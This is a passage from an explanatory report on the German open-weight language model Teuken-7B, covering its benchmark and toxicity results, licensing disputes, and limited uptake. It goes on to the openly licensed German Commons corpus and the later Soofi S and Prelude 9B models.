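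The comparison notably leaves out Google's Gemma 2 9B, which was trained by distillation and, at 9 billion parameters, is also over the paper's size limit. Thellmann and colleagues found that it had the most consistent results across languages of any small model, and that most medium-sized models offered only small gains over it. Their figures imply a typical HellaSwag score of about 60% for Gemma, below Teuken's 66.3%, but on MMLU Gemma scored far above Teuken and only slightly below the best small model's 59.4%.

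The best small model on MMLU was Qwen2-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is also missing from the comparison, though it appears to meet both of the paper's conditions. Qwen2 was weaker on ARC and HellaSwag, so it is hard to say where it would have finished overall. EuroLLM-9B, a European model for the same 24 languages and probably Teuken's closest rival, is also over the size limit.

The distinction between distilled and other models is also not entirely sharp, because the consortium tuned Teuken-7B partly on answers from Mixtral, a much larger model. This tuning came after pre-training and is a milder way of learning from a bigger model, but it somewhat resembles distillation.

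### Conversation and toxicity

Multiple-choice tests show little about how a model handles an open request, so Ali and colleagues used the two-part tasks from the consortium's instruction-tuning study, in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, with a language model as the judge. Teuken-7B did well in writing, role-play, the humanities and science, especially in German. It did noticeably worse in mathematics and programming, which the team says it had not optimised for. Teuken beat Salamandra on most tasks, but not in extracting information from a text or in reasoning in German and Italian.

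These results deserve some caution because the grades given by the language model in the earlier study often differed from those of human graders. Teuken-7B's weakness in mathematics and programming is the more reliable finding, since the team had no reason to exaggerate it.

The toxicity test, PolygloToxicityPrompts, gives a model the beginning of a text and has it write the rest. Ali and colleagues ran it in the same five languages, generating one continuation per prompt. Google's Perspective API, a text classifier, then rated each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1.

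| | Share of toxic continuations | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B | 7.6% | 0.152 |
| Bloomz-7B1 | 10.6% | 0.134 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.0% | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 0.219 |
| Salamandra-7B | 19.6% | 0.230 |

Teuken-7B produced toxic text least often. The consortium added a stronger filter for adult content late in training, which may have helped, though nobody has tested its effect separately.

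Ali and colleagues multiply the two columns to get an "expected toxicity" of 0.0116 for Teuken and 0.0142 for Bloomz, treating the second column as the severity of toxic text when it occurs. This is very probably a mistake. Tests of this kind normally count a text as toxic if it scores at least 0.5, and with that threshold the average among toxic texts could not be as low as 0.152. The second column is almost certainly the average over all continuations, which is already the expected toxicity, so multiplying it by the share of toxic texts counts that share twice. On this reading, Bloomz has the lowest average and Teuken the second lowest.

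Either way, Teuken-7B did better than Llama, Mistral and Salamandra on both measures. The paper's description of it as a "top choice for safety-focused applications" still goes too far, because the test covers offensive language in five languages and doesn't measure whether a model gives dangerous instructions or bad medical advice.

### Outside tests and newer models

Independent results are scarce. CodeSOTA's *Teuken-7B-instruct-commercial-v0.4* reproduces scores from a Polish leaderboard for the older version of the model:

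| Task | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of reviews | 73.7% | 193 |
| Judging emotions in a dialogue | 14.4% | 232 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 62.9% | 313 |
| Answering questions from a given text | 77.9% | 329 |

These low ranks are on a leaderboard with hundreds of entries, many of them for much larger models. The Polish testers also used the commercial edition of version 0.4, so their results reflect the November 2024 release more than version 0.6. According to Fraunhofer IAIS, the research edition scores one to two percent higher because its tuning data included datasets whose licences rule out commercial use.

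The most recent comparison is in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), which tested Soofi S, a German-English model from a later publicly funded consortium, against 16 other base models, including Teuken-7B. Its tables cover only the strongest competitors and give no score for Teuken, but the paper reports that Soofi S matched or beat every European model in the comparison on every German test, often by 10 to 30 points. Apertus 70B, a European model ten times Teuken's size, averaged 72.8% on the German tests, compared with 79.1% for Soofi S.

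Mehdi Ali and Michael Fromm, two of Teuken's main authors, were among the technical leads of Soofi, so this was not an outside test either. If anything, that makes the result more credible, because they had little reason to make their own earlier model look bad. Soofi S has about 30 billion parameters, so it needs much more memory than Teuken-7B. But it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, while Teuken-7B uses all seven billion, so it should take less computation per token. Its developers trained it on about 27 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Teuken-7B.

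## How was Teuken-7B received, and what open German work followed?

The ministry and the companies involved praised Teuken-7B, and several cloud providers offered it to customers, but there is little evidence of wide use. The main criticism was that the consortium called the model open source without publishing its training data. ScaDS.AI researchers helped build the German Commons, which addresses the copyright problem behind the decision not to publish. Two newer language models, Soofi S and Prelude 9B, were released with much more than their weights.

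### Praise, hosting and use

Most of the early praise came from people with a stake in the project. In the release announcement, TU Dresden and its partners quoted the ministry that paid for the model, the two Fraunhofer institutes that led the consortium and the German AI Association, which belonged to it. Bernhard Grill, director of Fraunhofer IIS, said such a model gave companies in fields like medicine and robotics more control, without "opaque third-party components". This overstated Teuken's transparency, since nobody outside the consortium could inspect its training data. Daniel Abbou, the association's managing director, hoped the project would lay the groundwork for later ones, which proved more accurate than Grill's claim.

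Deutsche Telekom was the first to sell access to Teuken-7B. Its IT services subsidiary, T-Systems, announced the offer for businesses and public authorities on 11 December 2024 in *Boost for digital sovereignty*. T-Systems' chief executive, Ferri Abolhassan, called Teuken "a flagship project 'Made in Germany'", according to TelecomTalk's *Deutsche Telekom Launches Open-Source AI Model for European Languages*. The consortium partner IONOS also hosts the model and documents it in *Teuken 7B*. NVIDIA's *Teuken-7B-instruct-commercial-v0.4 Overview* describes a trial service.

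These offers don't show that customers used Teuken, and the clearest evidence on public bodies suggests that they chose other models. The town of Nettetal, a customer of Telekom's cloud, runs open models "such as Mistral and Qwen", according to T-Systems. Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues (2025) found in *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung* that language-model projects in the federal administration mainly used open models from outside Europe, running on the government's own hardware. They recommended that the government consider developing an open model based on European norms and values, which is more or less how OpenGPT-X had described Teuken. However, they collected their data in early 2025, when Teuken was only a few months old.

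In a 2026 answer to parliament, the German government said that the federal administration's AI portal, KIPITZ, offered EuroLLM-9B, a rival to Teuken (Deutscher Bundestag, *Zum Vorhaben eines quelloffenen europäischen Sprachmodells*, "On plans for an open-source European language model"). Members of parliament had also asked how OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded language-model project, affected national AI projects. The government replied that it knew of no comparable multilingual model, although it had paid about 14 million euros for Teuken-7B, which is also multilingual.

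This may have been an oversight. The research ministry wrote the answer, but the economics ministry had funded OpenGPT-X. The research ministry also mistakenly credited EuroLLM to OpenEuroLLM instead of UTTER, a separate project. Even so, Teuken was evidently not well known in the part of government responsible for AI research.

Downloads were also modest around March 2026. Hugging Face counted 2,003 in a month for the instruction-tuned version 0.6, according to OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken 7B-instruct-v0.6*, and 898 for the commercial edition of version 0.4. The version 0.6 base model had 34, according to the *Model Card for Teuken 7B-base-v0.6*. Popular models on the platform get millions. Teuken's count excludes people who use it through a provider, but developers don't seem to have built much on it. Hugging Face listed only one fine-tuned descendant of the base model, probably the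 consortium's own instruction-tuned version.

### Is Teuken-7B open source?

The answer depends partly on the edition. The table combines the model cards with the list on Fraunhofer's *OpenGPT-X* page.

| Edition | Access and licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0.4, base | on request | not stated |
| Version 0.4, instruction-tuned, research | public download, research only | no |
| Version 0.4, instruction-tuned, commercial | public download, Apache 2.0 | yes |
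| Version 0.6, base | public download, CC BY-NC 4.0 | no |
| Version 0.6, instruction-tuned | public download, CC BY-NC 4.0 | no |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. CC BY-NC 4.0 forbids commercial use, so it does not meet the usual definition of open source, although Fraunhofer's page describes all of Teuken-7B as open source.

A company that wants to use Teuken commercially therefore has to use the older version 0.4, which lacks version 0.6's narrow lead over Llama 3.1 8B. According to OpenGPT-X, the commercial edition averaged 53.1% on the same four tests, which puts it behind both Llama and Salamandra.

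It is unclear why the consortium chose a stricter licence for version 0.6. The base model had no instruction tuning, so its licence can't be explained by restrictive instruction-tuning data, which was the reason for version 0.4's separate research edition. The base model's first 4 trillion training tokens also appear to be the same ones used for the Apache edition.

The most detailed outside assessment came from Blankvoort and Jitsev (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, which rates models on 14 aspects of openness. They concluded that "open weights" described Teuken-7B better than "open source". Jenia Jitsev works at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, which is part of one of the consortium's own partners.

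Blankvoort and Jitsev tried to trace the training data from the published descriptions. Some links were dead, one led to a search page with a single result, and two datasets required a University of Zurich account. They could not find the training code, or enough detail on how the team had reduced the amount of English text and increased the amount in other languages. Some of the datasets they could identify had restrictive licences. They were happier with the instruction-tuning data, which OpenGPT-X lists clearly. They also saw no strong reason for a company to pick Teuken over better-performing open-weight models.

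They assumed, probably wrongly, that the commercial edition left out the restrictively licensed part of the pre-training data. The release announcement mentions only a difference in the instruction-tuning data, so the commercial edition was probably trained on the same restricted sources as the research one. If anything, this strengthens their concern about licences.

After corresponding with Blankvoort and Jitsev, the developers published a training script and a new version of their paper with more detail on the data, according to an August 2025 addendum. The European Open Source AI Index's *Teuken* entry, last updated in March 2026, still lists no filtered training dataset. According to the entry, the script is hard to find and the documentation around it is unchanged from the software the team had copied. The script's file name suggests that it covers only the part of training after 3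 trillion tokens.

The entry slightly overstates Teuken's openness in one respect. It credits the model with public base weights, linking to version 0.6, and with an Apache licence, linking to version 0.4, but no single version has both. Teuken-7B is an open-weight model with fairly good documentation.

### The German Commons

Publishing the training data would have been difficult because copyright in a web page normally belongs to whoever wrote it, and nobody can ask millions of authors for permission. Developers can avoid this problem by releasing only the weights, but then outsiders cannot check what went into the model.

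For *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) collected German text that anyone may republish. The collection has 154.56 billion tokens in 35.78 million documents from 41 sources, and they describe it as the largest of its kind.

Four of the eight authors list a ScaDS.AI affiliation: Christopher Schröder and Christopher Akiki in Leipzig, and Lukas Gienapp and Martin Potthast at the University of Kassel. None of the eight worked on Teuken-7B, and none is from Dresden. ScaDS.AI also helped fund the work, alongside separate grants from the federal research ministry and the EU project OpenWebSearch.eu.

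Akiki had earlier contributed to BigScience and BigCode, the international collaborations that built the open models BLOOM and StarCoder, respectively. The German Commons uses quality filters partly based on those for BigScience's training corpus, and takes some of its text from The Stack, BigCode's collection of openly licensed files from GitHub.

Every document must have an explicit licence that allows redistribution, modification and commercial use. The team accepted public-domain text, licences that require attribution, and copyleft licences, which require anyone who republishes the text to keep the same terms. Accepting copyleft let them include Wikipedia. They rejected research-only and non-commercial licences. They also rejected datasets whose licence covers the compilation but not the texts inside it, which excludes most web crawls.

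The team started with the German part of Common Corpus, an existing multilingual collection. Applying stricter licence and quality rules reduced this part from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. The other roughly 85 billion tokens came from newer versions of known datasets and from sources that nobody had included before.

**Filtering.** Much of the text was scanned from print using optical character recognition (OCR), so the team first repaired common faults such as words split across lines. It then dropped texts shorter than 32 tokens and any that a language detector rated less than 65% likely to be German. It also removed documents beyond the 5th or 95th percentile on measures such as average word length and repetition. It then deleted near-identical paragraphs and replaced personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. About half of the input remained, compared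 with 3% of the web text that OpenGPT-X filtered. Much of what the team removed was in other languages.

| Domain | Tokens (billions) | Share | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 72.67 | 47.0% | German newspapers from 1671 to 1994 |
| Culture | 54.49 | 35.3% | public-domain books and periodicals |
| Web | 19.89 | 12.9% | YouTube subtitles |
| Politics | 3.57 | 2.3% | EU publications |
| Law | 2.99 | 1.9% | German court decisions |
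| Science | 0.84 | 0.5% | open-access papers |
| Economics | 0.11 | 0.1% | public procurement notices |

The corpus's obvious weakness is the age of its text. Three newspaper archives and one collection of public-domain books supply 122 billion tokens, or 79% of the total. Removing these sources, along with the smaller historical collections and speech transcripts, leaves only about 12 billion tokens of modern written German. A model trained on the German Commons alone would probably produce old-fashioned German and have little information about the present. It would also be trained on OCR errors, which are especially common with umlauts. Gienapp and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call adding contemporary text "paramount".

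The token count also makes the collection look larger than it is, because the team counted with GPT-2's English tokenizer, which splits German into many small pieces. If that tokenizer produces 1.5 times as many tokens as Teuken's, for example, the collection would come to about 103 billion Teuken tokens. Teuken's first 4 trillion training tokens included 349 billion tokens of German.

The paper's breakdown by licence adds up to 169 billion tokens instead of 154.56 billion. The difference is almost exactly the size of the YouTube subtitles, so the team probably counted them twice in that breakdown. The lower total is more reliable because it matches the list of sources.

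Gienapp and colleagues relied on the licences that providers stated and did not check them independently. They tried to limit the risk by using established sources such as libraries, universities and public authorities. This seems reasonable for a national library's scans of old newspapers. It is less convincing for the YouTube subtitles, which make up 9% of the collection, because people can put an open licence on a video they don't own.

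In a test for toxic language, no paragraph scored above 3 on a scale from 0 to 7. But the team sampled up to 10,000 paragraphs from each source regardless of its size, so news made up only about a tenth of the sample but nearly half of the collection. The newspapers also span the Nazi years. The paper reports little difference between domains, which is reassuring, but a sample weighted by size would better represent the text a model would be trained on.

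More importantly, the team did not train a model on the collection. They assessed the data only with statistics and automatic classifiers, so the paper cannot show how good a model trained on it would be. The German Commons looks most useful as part of a larger mix of training data. Each document has a licence tag and each source has its own files, so developers can, for example, take the court decisions and Wikipedia text and leave out most of the old newspapers.

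### Soofi S and Prelude 9B

Soofi S, released in July 2026, is the closest thing to a successor to Teuken-7B. The economics ministry funded both projects, and the German AI Association, which had handled communication for OpenGPT-X, coordinated the new consortium. Seven of Teuken's authors, all from Fraunhofer IAIS, worked on Soofi S. Mehdi Ali, Michael Fromm and Max Lübbering led the technical work, Alex Jude and Richard Rutmann were in the core team, and Nicolas Flores-Herr and Joachim Köhler were advisers. DFKI and Fraunhofer IIS also took part in both projects. Droste and colleagues list no affiliations with TU Dresden, ScaDS.AI or Jülich.

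The design draws less on Teuken. The team copied the architecture of Nemotron 3 Nano, a model from the American chip company NVIDIA, and used NVIDIA's training software. Existing programs could therefore run the new model from the first day. The shared architecture also allowed a clean comparison, because any difference from NVIDIA's model should come mainly from the data and training. Soofi S covers two languages, compared with Teuken's 24. German made up 15.3% of the data pool for the second phase of training, or roughly 960 billion tokens including repeats. That is about six times the size of the German Commons, which indicates how far openly licensed German text falls short of current demand.

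Training ran from 24 March to 13 May 2026 on up to 512 GPUs at Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich. It took about 253,000 GPU hours, less than a third of Teuken's total, although the same rough formula as before gives about twice as many arithmetic operations:

6 × (3.2 × 10⁹) × (26.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.1 × 10²³.

The newer chips are simply much faster.

Droste and colleagues complain that most "open" models are released as weights only, which describes Teuken-7B fairly well. For Soofi S, they promised the weights, selected checkpoints (copies saved during training), the training and evaluation code, and token counts for every data source. They planned to publish the data only where licences allow, and some of it came from commercial suppliers, so nobody outside the project can rebuild the whole dataset. Soofi S is much more open than Teuken-7B, but not fully open.

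The OpenEuroLLM project began in February 2025 with 20.65 million euros from the EU. Its German members include Jülich, Fraunhofer and Aleph Alpha, all former OpenGPT-X partners, according to a list in a parliamentary question to the government. TU Dresden is not on that list. The project's first model, Prelude 9B, has little visible connection to Teuken beyond the shared institutions. It follows the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and has its own tokenizer for European languages.

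OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes a base model trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages, using 1,024 GPUs of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. The release includes the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code, logs and most of the training data. The data for the final training phase and an instruction-tuned version were still to come. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the data. All other languages share the remaining 20%, compared with about 50% for Teuken. Neither of the two later projects kept Teuken's most distinctive feature, the large share of text in smaller European languages.

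OpenEuroLLM released everything for Prelude under Apache 2.0, but much of the training data comes from web crawls, including DCLM, which Teuken also used. A licence on the collection does not give anyone rights to the pages inside it. Anyone can now inspect most of Prelude's training data, but much of it would not meet the German Commons' licence rules.
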